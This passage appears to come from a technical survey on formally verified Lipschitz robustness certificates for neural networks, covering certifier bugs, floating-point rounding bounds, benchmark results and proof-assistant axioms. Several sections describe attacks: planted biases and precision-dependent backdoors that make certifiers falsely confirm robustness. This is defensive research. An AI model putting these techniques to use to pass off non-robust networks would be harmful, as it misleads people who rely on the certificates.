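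Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying code takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. That is practical for two short loops and a norm computation, but too much work for most symbolic verifiers, which are larger programs.

### Three faults in the earlier certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the code of Leino and colleagues certify predictions that are not robust. Two rely on numerical errors and one on a mistake in the program's logic. None contradicts the theorems in the 2021 paper.

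The fault behind the 8,682 attacked images comes from the normalisation step of power iteration. After each multiplication, the method should divide the vector $v$ by its length, but the code divided by $\|v\| + 10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes almost no difference unless the weights are small. Tobler and colleagues give the example of a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$. Multiplying by $W^{\mathsf T}W$ shrinks a vector of length 1 to $10^{-10}$, a tenth of the added constant. Normalising then gives it a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and each further round makes the vector about ten times shorter.

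The layer's true Lipschitz constant is $10^{-5}$, but the code returned $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$. A short vector alone would not cause this, because the ratio $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ does not depend on the length of $v$. The result makes sense if the code also adds $10^{-9}$ to $\|v\|^2$ in the final ratio. After four rounds $\|v\|$ is about $9 \times 10^{-5}$, so its square is $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$, and

$$10^{-5}\sqrt{\frac{8.1}{8.1 + 1}} \approx 9.43 \times 10^{-6}.$$

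The error is 6 percent here and grows quickly as the weights shrink, which is why repeated halving was so effective. An attacker could publish a network prepared this way and advertise it as robust, and the faulty certifier would falsely confirm the claim. The Dafny method for norms rules out this fault with an `ensures` clause that requires the result to be at least `OpNorm(M)`. For the same two-layer example, whose true margin constant is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the verified certifier computed about $2.002 \times 10^{-5}$, while the faulty code gave $1.887 \times 10^{-5}$.

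The logical mistake concerns tied scores. When computing $F_\bot$, the program should leave out only the predicted class, but the code left out every class whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores are equal, no class remains, $F_\bot$ becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the prediction at every distance. Such an input actually lies on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the class.

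Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs whose scores are all zero, and the code certified them on networks for all three image collections. In a network without biases, the zero vector is always such an input. The postcondition of `Certify` excludes this fault, because some networks with tied scores are not robust at any positive distance. The verified code compares class positions, not scores. When scores tie, the margin is zero, so the test `L[j][c] * eps >= 0` succeeds and the method returns `false`.

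The last fault is underflow, which affects the toy network that Tobler and colleagues built with weights near $10^{-38}$. Computing a vector's length requires squaring these weights, which gives about $10^{-76}$, and the 32-bit floating-point format rounds that to zero. The code therefore computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified every prediction at every distance, although the network changes its answer at the input 0. The specification prevents this by using exact fractions, which never round a non-zero weight to zero.

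### Results on three image collections

Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes and 10,000 test images.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Hidden units in total | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Distance $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
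| Time to compute the bounds | 17 min | 20 min | 19 h |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Verified robust accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Gap to the unverified estimate | 0.01 points | 0.03 points | 0.22 points |

The last row compares the verified robust accuracy with the figure that Leino and colleagues' code gives for the same network. On these ordinary networks, replacing the estimates with proved bounds barely lowers that accuracy. The small gaps also suggest that the faults had little effect here, but nobody could have known this without a sound certifier to compare with.

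To estimate how many robust images the certifier misses, Tobler and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with three standard methods. The share of images on which every attack failed was 1.72 percentage points higher than the certified share. At most 1.72 percent of the images are therefore robust but uncertified, and the true share may be lower because a better attack might succeed on more images.

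The corresponding gap on CIFAR-10 is much wider. Murray's attacks succeeded on at least 33.4 percent of the test images, which leaves 20.5 percent neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose for this network.

The Lipschitz certifier did far better than DeepPoly on Fashion MNIST but trailed it by about 2 points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. Ignoring rounding in the network, Murray measured DeepPoly's verified robust accuracy as 97.09 percent on MNIST, 49.43 percent on Fashion MNIST and 41.26 percent on CIFAR-10. DeepPoly had the easier task, because it certified only a box that fits inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. However, the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which probably helped the Lipschitz certifier.

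Murray also trained networks for other tasks and certified them with the same real-arithmetic test. One network sorts handwritten characters into 62 classes and reached a verified robust accuracy of 75.37 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and an ordinary accuracy of 83.07 percent. Another distinguishes particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background events, and Murray ran the certifier on all 500,000 cases in its test set.

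### How far unverified certification has scaled

The Dafny certifier handles only dense networks with ReLU activations and no biases. Biases would be easy to add, since they cancel in every difference, and Murray's version already allows them. Convolutional layers would take more work. A more serious limitation is the low accuracy on CIFAR-10, which comes from the network rather than the verification. Tobler and colleagues suggest that dense ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and globally robust on this dataset.

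Unverified Lipschitz certification works with much larger and more accurate networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. Almost all of the networks' weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector and have spectral norm 1. Between these multiplications, each network shifts some channels by one pixel to mix information from neighbouring positions, and replaces some values with their absolute values. None of these operations can increase a distance, so the product bound is 1 without computing any norms. The table compares the results at a distance of about 0.141.

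| Network | Parameters | Images | Accuracy | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues | 1.8 million | CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 35.95% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images. At a distance of 1, about seven times larger, the 2-billion-parameter model for that distance has 41.0 percent accuracy and certifies 22.4 percent of the test images correctly. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2 percent. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised the certified accuracy at this distance from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no further gain.

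These certificates assume that every matrix is exactly orthogonal. During training, Hu and colleagues approximate the matrix exponential that keeps the matrices orthogonal, so errors accumulate. They correct these errors once per pass through the training data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Each of the 32 blocks multiplies by three such matrices, so if every norm were 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be about 1.10, and certified distances could be 10 percent too large.

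Networks that rely on power iteration have a similar problem. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) calculates that guaranteeing an error below 10 percent for a 27-layer convolutional network takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, far more than many published methods use.

A verified certifier for a network like LipNeXt seems within reach. For a nearly orthogonal matrix, a safe norm bound takes only one matrix product, because

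$$\|W\|^2 = \|W^{\mathsf T}W\| \;\le\; 1 + \|W^{\mathsf T}W - I\|_F.$$

The specification would also need definitions of the shifts, the absolute values and the final pooling step, with a counterpart of `MarginRecursive` for each. The proofs should be short, because a shift that wraps around the edge of the image only rearranges the entries of a vector, and the absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1. The pooling step takes the length of each channel, which by the triangle inequality changes by no more than the channel does.

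## When the network runs in floating-point arithmetic

The Dafny proof assumes that the scores passed to the certifier are the network's exact outputs. Deployed networks almost always compute in floating point, often in the 32-bit format float32. A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The processor rounds the result of every operation to that precision. The proof of the product bound treats each layer as an exact function, so it does not cover these rounding errors.

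A network with one input and one hidden unit shows what can go wrong. The hidden unit adds $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ to the input, and the output layer subtracts it again:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}.$$

In exact arithmetic, $F(x) = x$ for every $x$ above $-2^{24}$, and the product bound is 1 because both weights are 1. But between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$, float32 contains only even whole numbers. For $x = 1$, the sum lies halfway between two of them, the processor rounds it down to $2^{24}$, and the output is 0. The next float32 number after 1 is larger by only $2^{-23}$, about 0.00000012, but its sum rounds up to $2^{24} + 2$, and the output is 2.

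The output jumps by 2 when the input moves by $2^{-23}$, so the executed network stretches this distance by a factor of $2^{24}$. Float32 has finitely many numbers, so the executed function does have a Lipschitz constant, but it is too large to be useful for certification.

Ordinary networks show the same effect on a smaller scale. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by at most $10^{-6}$ and plotted the change in the scores. The scores fluctuated irregularly. In exact arithmetic they would have changed linearly, because every ReLU unit stayed in the same state.

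### Earlier attacks that exploit rounding

Rounding can invalidate a certificate either in the certifier's own calculation or in the network's execution.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited errors in the certifier's calculation. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|$, but a program that computes this in floating point can return a slightly larger number. They moved an input towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tried many neighbouring floating-point inputs. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded in about half the cases when they also measured the input change in floating point, and in about 5 percent when they required a guaranteed upper bound on the change to stay within the certified radius.

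Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the number of inputs and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. When they used interval arithmetic with outward rounding instead, every attack on the random classifiers failed. Tobler and colleagues avoid the same errors by using exact fractions. Both methods give a trustworthy radius for the network in exact arithmetic, but the actual network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

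Jia and Rinard exploited rounding in the network itself. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning that in exact arithmetic it would prove every robust input robust. They dimmed a test image until the verifier barely certified it, then used the verifier to find the input within the allowed distance that came closest to being misclassified. They changed that input's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding changed the classification. They tried each of 64 images with five convolution routines and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

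This attack works only when the certificate has almost no slack. CROWN, which overestimates how far the outputs can move, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from it only with a network constructed for the purpose. A Lipschitz certifier also overestimates, often by a large factor, so its slack might have been enough to cover the rounding error.

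### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

Murray showed with counterexamples that the slack is not always enough. Murray tested the Dafny certifier on the three image networks from its original evaluation, running them in float32 with standard rounding. Each counterexample pairs an input that the certifier passes with a second input that is within the certified distance but that the executed network puts in a different class. Murray rechecked every reported pair in exact arithmetic.

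One search allowed any float32 inputs and any distance. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and bisected back towards the image. It found counterexamples for all three networks, at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and Murray stopped after 30 per network. In float16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, the distances were between 0.0004 and 0.009. Even float64 had counterexamples, at distances of $5 \times 10^{-15}$ and below.

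Counterexamples appear at such small distances because the slack that an overestimated $L_j$ adds to $L_j\,\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the rounding error stays about the same size. These distances are many orders of magnitude below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which the networks are normally certified.

Another search used those normal distances and checked only test images and nearby images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. It found no counterexample on the three networks. The networks' rounding errors are tiny, and most certified images pass the test by a comfortable margin.

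That changes if an attacker chooses the network's parameters. As in the one-unit example, Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, the scores hardly change, apart from a small effect on which ReLU units are on, and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same because they ignore biases. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the output layer sums 128 of these large values, each multiplied by a weight. Subtracting the bias restores the small scores but leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before.

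| Network | Added bias | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

All these counterexamples are at the normal distances and use 8-bit images. The search can miss some, so the true numbers may be higher. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. A certifier based only on exact arithmetic cannot distinguish such a network from a harmless one, because the Lipschitz bounds are the same and the margins are almost the same.

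Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different machines. The calculation $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. A network with a backdoor that depends on this result classified 98.11 percent of digits correctly in float64 and 0.11 percent in float32. The trigger for a second backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$ and subtracts it again. Calculated from left to right, the result is 512. If $2^{24}$ comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed both backdoors, although none of the eight environments they tried summed in an order that triggers the second.

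### A rounding bound for one layer

Murray's remedy keeps the exact network's Lipschitz bound and adds a deviation bound, which limits how far the executed network's outputs can be from the exact ones. The deviation bound must hold at $x$ and at every other input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

It starts from the standard model of floating-point error. Let $\mathrm{fl}$ denote a computed result. For a single operation $\circ$ that does not overflow,

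$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta) + \eta, \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

In float32, $u = 2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}$. The term $\eta$ is at most $2^{-150}$ in absolute value and matters only when a product or quotient is extremely close to zero. Murray tracks it throughout, but the formulas below omit it.

In a dot product of length $n$ the errors add up to at most $\gamma_n \sum_i |a_i b_i|$, where $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$ as in the float64 version of Gram iteration. Applied to each row of a weight matrix, this means that the layer computes

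$$\mathrm{fl}(W\hat z) = (W + \Delta W)\,\hat z, \qquad |\Delta W| \le \gamma_n\,|W| \text{ in every entry}.$$

Here $\hat z$ is the layer's floating-point input, and $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$. If each entry of a non-negative matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of the corresponding entry of another matrix, then its spectral norm is also at least as large. Hence $\|\Delta W\| \le \gamma_n \|\,|W|\,\|$. The certifier needs both $\|W\|$ and $\|\,|W|\,\|$ for each layer, and it gets them from Gram iteration. $\gamma_n$ is about 0.000008 for a layer with 128 inputs and about 0.00018 for one with 3,072 inputs.

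Adding the bias rounds the result again. ReLU adds no rounding error, because it returns either its input or zero. The theory also covers the absolute value and other activations that the computer evaluates exactly, but not tanh and sigmoid, whose implementations round.

### Following the error through the network

Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, so the method first limits the size of the activations. For every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the exact output of layer $k$ has length at most $r_k$, where

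$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon, \qquad r_k = \|W_k\|\,r_{k-1} + \|b_k\|.$$

Let $D_k$ be a bound on the distance between the executed and exact outputs of layer $k$, again for all these inputs. The network receives its input exactly, so $D_0 = 0$. For a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs, set $\kappa_k = \gamma_n + u(1 + \gamma_n)$. Then

$$D_k = \big(\|W_k\| + \kappa_k \|\,|W_k|\,\|\big)\,D_{k-1} \;+\; \kappa_k \|\,|W_k|\,\|\;r_{k-1} \;+\; u\,\|b_k\|.$$

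The $D_{k-1}$ term covers error from earlier layers. The weights can amplify this error by at most $\|W_k\|$, and the small extra factor allows for rounding of the part of the activations that is itself error. The $r_{k-1}$ term covers new rounding in this layer. Within $\kappa_k$, $\gamma_n$ accounts for rounding in the dot products, and $u(1+\gamma_n)$ accounts for rounding their results when the bias is added. The last term covers the rounding due to the size of the bias.

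In the one-unit example, applying this formula to both layers gives an upper bound of about 4 on the output error for inputs near 1. The actual error there is at most 1.

The rounding model also requires that no number exceeds the largest float32 value, $F_{\max} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The executed activations entering layer $k$ have length at most $r_{k-1} + D_{k-1}$. Let $w_i$ be the rows of $W_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products in any of the layer's dot products sum to at most

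$$S_k = \max_i \|w_i\|\,(r_{k-1} + D_{k-1}).$$

No single product exceeds $M_k$, the largest weight in absolute value times the same length. The layer cannot overflow if

$$S_k(1 + \gamma_n) + \max_i |b_{k,i}| < F_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_k < F_{\max}.$$

The error bounds assume that nothing overflows, and the overflow conditions use the error bounds. Murray avoids circularity by working forward one layer at a time. The overflow check for layer $k$ needs only $D_{k-1}$, and $D_k$ is derived after that check. All six networks in the evaluation pass these checks easily in float32.

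*LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth. This follows from the recursion, in which every layer multiplies the inherited error by roughly $\|W_k\|$. Training a network to have a small product bound therefore also limits how much rounding errors can grow. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) derives a similar recursion for the relative error of each activation, but it covers a single execution rather than all the inputs within $\varepsilon$, as a certificate must.

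### The corrected margin test

The last layer gets its own bound, because only the differences between scores matter. Let $w_c$ and $w_j$ be the rows of $W_K$ for the predicted class and a competing class, and let $q_j = \|\,|w_c| + |w_j|\,\|$. The executed margin $\hat m_j$ differs from the exact margin $m_j$ by at most

$$E_j = \big(\|w_c - w_j\| + \kappa_K\,q_j\big)\,D_{K-1} + \kappa_K\,q_j\,r_{K-1} + u\,(|b_c| + |b_j|).$$

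The error from earlier layers passes through the difference of the rows, as in the margin Lipschitz bound. New rounding error depends on $q_j$, the sum of absolute values, because the processor rounds the two scores separately and their errors may not cancel.

The certifier calculates this bound twice. $E_j^{\text{ball}}$ covers every input within $\varepsilon$, while $E_j^{x}$ covers only $x$ and so starts from $r_0 = \|x\|$. For any float32 input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$,

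$$\hat m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x') - E_j^{\text{ball}}$$
$$\ge\; m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_j^{\text{ball}}$$
$$\ge\; \hat m_j(x) - E_j^{x} - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_j^{\text{ball}}.$$

The argument passes from the executed network to the exact one at $x'$, uses the Lipschitz bound where it is valid, and returns to the executed network at $x$, whose scores the certifier can see. The corrected test is therefore

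$$\hat m_j(x) \;>\; L_j\,\varepsilon + E_j^{x} + E_j^{\text{ball}}.$$

If this holds for every competing class and the overflow checks pass, the executed network gives the same class to every float32 input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Murray proved this in Rocq. The bound $L_j$ only has to be valid within that distance, so a local bound would also work.

For the earlier two-input network with matrix $A$, the two corrections at $(2,-1)$ add up to about 0.000016 in float32, which reduces the certified radius of 0.316 by less than 0.000002. In float16, they add up to about 0.133 and reduce the radius to 0.302.

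The networks with planted biases fail the corrected test. In the altered MNIST network, 128 hidden units each have a bias of one million, so $r_{K-1}$ is more than 11 million. The term $\kappa_K\,q_j\,r_{K-1}$ alone is then at least 87 times $q_j$.

### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

Like the product bound, the deviation bound multiplies worst cases, so it can be far larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, an engineer can measure part of the error by also running the network in float64, which represents every float32 weight exactly and has a $u$ about 500 million times smaller than float32's.

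Murray's "hybrid" mode measures the distance between the float32 and float64 activations of the last hidden layer at $x$. Writing $\hat z^{64}$ and $D^{64}$ for the activations and deviation bound of the float64 run, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\hat z_{K-1}(x) - z_{K-1}(x)\| \;\le\; \|\hat z_{K-1}(x) - \hat z^{64}_{K-1}(x)\| + D^{64}_{K-1}.$$

The right-hand side replaces $D_{K-1}$ in $E_j^x$. It cannot replace it in $E_j^{\text{ball}}$, which covers far too many inputs to measure one by one.

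The float64 run can still improve $E_j^{\text{ball}}$ by giving smaller limits on the activations. The "measured-radii" mode replaces $r_k$ with

$$\|\hat z^{64}_k(x)\| + \varepsilon\,\|W_k\| \cdots \|W_1\| + D^{64}_k.$$

This is the measured length at $x$, plus the furthest the activations can move when the input moves by $\varepsilon$, plus the possible error in the measurement. In the two-input example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the original formula bounds the length of the hidden activations by 17.0. Their length at $(2,-1)$ is 6.71, and they can move by at most 2.01, so the new bound is 8.72.

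Each certificate then needs another run of the network. On a laptop, the measured-radii mode took 5 to 16 milliseconds per input, 2 to 3.5 times as long as the standard mode.

### How many certificates remain

Murray first confirmed that the new certifier rejects every counterexample from the searches in all three modes. At the normal distances, it certifies nothing on the networks with planted biases.

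The next table gives the share of test inputs that the certifier passes in float32, whether or not the prediction is correct. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle collisions. The HIGGS network has five hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Exact arithmetic | Standard | Hybrid | Measured radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.62% | 95.65% |
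| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.80% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 30.14% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 78.21% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.59% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 75.80% | 76.24% |

Accounting for rounding makes little difference on most of the networks, but on CIFAR-10 the standard mode loses 27 percentage points. Using the measurements recovers about half of that loss.

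The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 points, so network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss. Murray attributes the difference to the length of the input vector relative to $\varepsilon$. The rounding corrections grow with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz part of the test grows with $\varepsilon$. The starting radius $r_0$ averages 29.2 for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for EMNIST, and CIFAR-10 also uses a smaller $\varepsilon$, so $r_0/\varepsilon$ is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. The rounding corrections average 0.08 times $L_j\,\varepsilon$ on EMNIST and 1.09 times $L_j\,\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10, where they more than double the margin that an image needs.

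This explanation may be incomplete, because the ratio $r_0/\varepsilon$ is six times larger for CIFAR-10 than for EMNIST, but the relative correction is about 14 times larger. The longer dot products in the first layer probably contribute, since they have 3,072 terms for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST.

Wider networks also lose more. Murray trained HIGGS networks with 128 to 1,024 units per hidden layer. The loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points in standard mode but stayed at or below 1.4 points with measured radii.

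In float64 the corrections are so small that the certifier loses no certificates on these networks. In float16 it certifies nothing in any mode. In that format $u$ is $2^{-11}$, so each operation can introduce a relative error 8,192 times as large as in float32. The certifier rejects any network in which $nu$ reaches 1, because the bounds are then useless, and for the first CIFAR-10 layer $nu$ is 1.5.

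### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared the Lipschitz certifier with GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors in ETH Zurich's verification toolkit ERAN. Murray describes ERAN as the only other public tool that accounts for floating-point execution on networks of this size. The table shows verified robust accuracy, with the certifier in measured-radii mode.

| Network | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, float32 | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, float32 (adjusted) | DeepPoly, float32 (as shipped) |
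|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly is ahead by 5 points in exact arithmetic but far behind in float32. The difference comes from how the tools account for rounding. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that each substitution in GPUPoly's linear bound propagation is a matrix multiplication in interval arithmetic. GPUPoly widens every product to allow for rounding, and the widening compounds over the depth and width of the network. The Lipschitz certifier adds only one correction to each margin.

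As in the exact-arithmetic comparison, DeepPoly certifies a smaller region, but the way the networks were trained probably favours the Lipschitz certifier. ERAN limits the change in each pixel separately, so Murray divided $\varepsilon$ by the square root of the number of pixels. For MNIST, a distance of 0.3 becomes a maximum change of 0.0107 per pixel.

The adjusted column comes from Murray's modified version of GPUPoly's float64 mode, not from a released tool. GPUPoly's own float32 mode also performs its analysis in float32, and the rounding in that analysis ruins most of the results. Murray therefore changed the float64 mode to widen each product by the float32 rounding error. The modified version does not account for the full float32 error in additions, so it is not a sound float32 verifier. This omission favours DeepPoly, and in every test case the modified version verified at least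 as much as the released float32 mode.

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly is sound for every rounding mode and every order of summation. This claim is broader than Murray's theorem, which assumes round-to-nearest. Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but they found that the CPU version of DeepPoly, which its developers had also described as sound for floating point, missed the backdoor that depends on summation order.

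### Which executions the certificate covers

The dot-product bound holds for any order of summation, so it also covers the trigger with 512 ones. It allows an error of about 1,028 there, which is enough to cover both possible results, 512 and 0. The certificate does not cover a change of precision, however, because it applies only to the format for which the certifier calculated $u$.

The theorem's rounding model does not cover some software. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces float32 results smaller than $2^{-126}$ with zero, and therefore ran the experiments with a separate NumPy program. Extending the theory to such software only requires increasing the tiny $\eta$ terms, which hardly affects the bounds in float32. Murray has worked out this extension on paper but not in Rocq.

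Fast convolution algorithms are a harder case. The Winograd method rearranges a convolution to use fewer multiplications, so it no longer calculates plain dot products, and its rounding errors are larger. Jia and Rinard had the most success against this routine, finding counterexamples for 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32. Murray expects that modelling this could make certificates possible at low precision, since the error from long sums would then depend on the much smaller float32 value of $u$.

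Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding errors. If all activations are multiples of one fixed step and all weights are multiples of another, every exact dot product is a multiple of the two steps' product. When that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so every machine would produce the same output. But rounding activations to a grid makes them discontinuous, so the network would no longer be Lipschitz even in exact arithmetic. A Lipschitz certifier would still need a deviation bound, this time between the network with the grid and the one without it.

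## What each machine-checked result assumes and guarantees

Rocq has checked the proof of Murray's rounding theorem, but the program that issues the certificates is ordinary Python. The label "formally verified" doesn't show which parts were checked. To understand what a result guarantees, readers need to know exactly what the theorem states, which axioms its proof uses, which code runs outside the proof, and how the trained weights were imported.

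The table answers them for the main developments, including the Isabelle library that Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, document.

| Development | Statement | Added axioms | Code outside the proof | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues, Dafny | If the program returns "true", the prediction is robust in exact arithmetic | Cauchy–Schwarz, two facts about spectral norms | Dafny's translation, solver and compiler; the running network | Data that the program reads; the proof covers all weights |
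| Murray, Rocq | If the checks pass, the prediction is robust in floating point | A spectral norm with nine properties | The whole certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python; the running network | Data that the Python program reads |
| Brucker and Stell, Isabelle | An explicit bound for each layer; existence of a bound for the network | None in the Lipschitz lemmas | The importer for trained models | The importer turns them into Isabelle definitions |
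| Goujon, Lean | Norm-constrained ReLU networks can approximate every map with Lipschitz bound 1 | None | None | None |
| Basu and colleagues, Lean | Error inequalities for linear maps and for numbers | None reported | The code that runs and measures the models | They never enter Lean |

### Axioms that developers add

Tobler and colleagues assume three facts: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the identity $\|M^{\mathsf T}M\| = \|M\|^2$, and the inequality $\|M\| \le \|M\|_F$. All are textbook theorems, so a reader only has to check that the Dafny versions match the textbook.

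Their development also contains two less visible assumptions. The ghost functions for the exact square root and operator norm have a postcondition but no body:

```dafny
ghost function Sqrt(x: real): (r: real)
  requires x >= 0.0
  ensures r >= 0.0 && r * r == x
```

Dafny assumes this postcondition without proof, so the declaration amounts to an axiom that every non-negative number has a square root. This is true of the real numbers, but without the `requires` line the axiom would also give −1 a real square root, and Dafny could then prove anything, including that every network is robust. The paper also uses Weyl's inequality to bound the effect of cutting off decimals, but doesn't state whether Dafny proved it. Readers can check this in the source code, because a lemma without a body is an assumption.

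Murray's Appendix A lists ten axioms. One asserts that a spectral norm exists, and the other nine give its properties. It is never negative, it is zero for the zero matrix, it satisfies the triangle inequality, and multiplying a matrix by $c \ge 0$ multiplies its norm by $c$. It also satisfies

$$\|Av\| \le \|A\|\,\|v\|, \quad \|A\| \le \|A\|_F, \quad \|A^{\mathsf T}A\| = \|A\|^2, \quad \|A^{\mathsf T}\| = \|A\|,$$

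and if every entry of $B$ is at least the absolute value of the corresponding entry of $A$, then $\|A\| \le \|B\|$. Rocq's command `Print Assumptions` shows that Murray's numbered results use no axioms beyond these ten and six from Rocq's standard library. Five of the six come with its real numbers, and the sixth concerns proofs of equality.

The ten axioms cannot contradict each other, because the real spectral norm satisfies all of them, and it is the only function that does. The inequality for $\|Av\|$ forces any function that satisfies the axioms to be at least the spectral norm. The identity for $A^{\mathsf T}A$ and the Frobenius limit force it to be at most every bound that Gram iteration produces, and those bounds converge to the spectral norm.

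The axiom that compares entries shows how small a slip can ruin a development. Suppose it required only that the absolute values of $B$'s entries be large enough, so that $B$ itself could have negative entries. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $A$ and $B$ have the same absolute values, but $\|A\| = 2$ and $\|B\| = \sqrt2$. The altered axiom would imply $2 \le \sqrt 2$, a contradiction from which any certificate could be proved in Rocq. Replacing axioms with proofs removes this risk, and some of those proofs already exist. For example, Mathlib has a proof of the identity for $A^{\mathsf T}A$.

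### Axiom listings, `sorry` and native evaluation in Lean

Lean tracks the axioms behind each proof, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* notes. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a named theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on at most three standard axioms, and any others in the list need an explanation. Of the three, `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type.

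One such name is `sorryAx`. Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean treats the goal as an axiom and issues a warning. The following lines complete the earlier sketch of the product bound, except that the ReLU lemma has no proof.

```lean
theorem relu_lipschitz (k : ℕ) :
    LipschitzWith 1 (relu (n := k)) := sorry

theorem Net.lipschitz_relu {m n : ℕ} (N : Net m n) :
    LipschitzWith N.bound N.eval :=
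  N.lipschitz relu_lipschitz

#print axioms Net.lipschitz_relu   -- the list includes sorryAx
```

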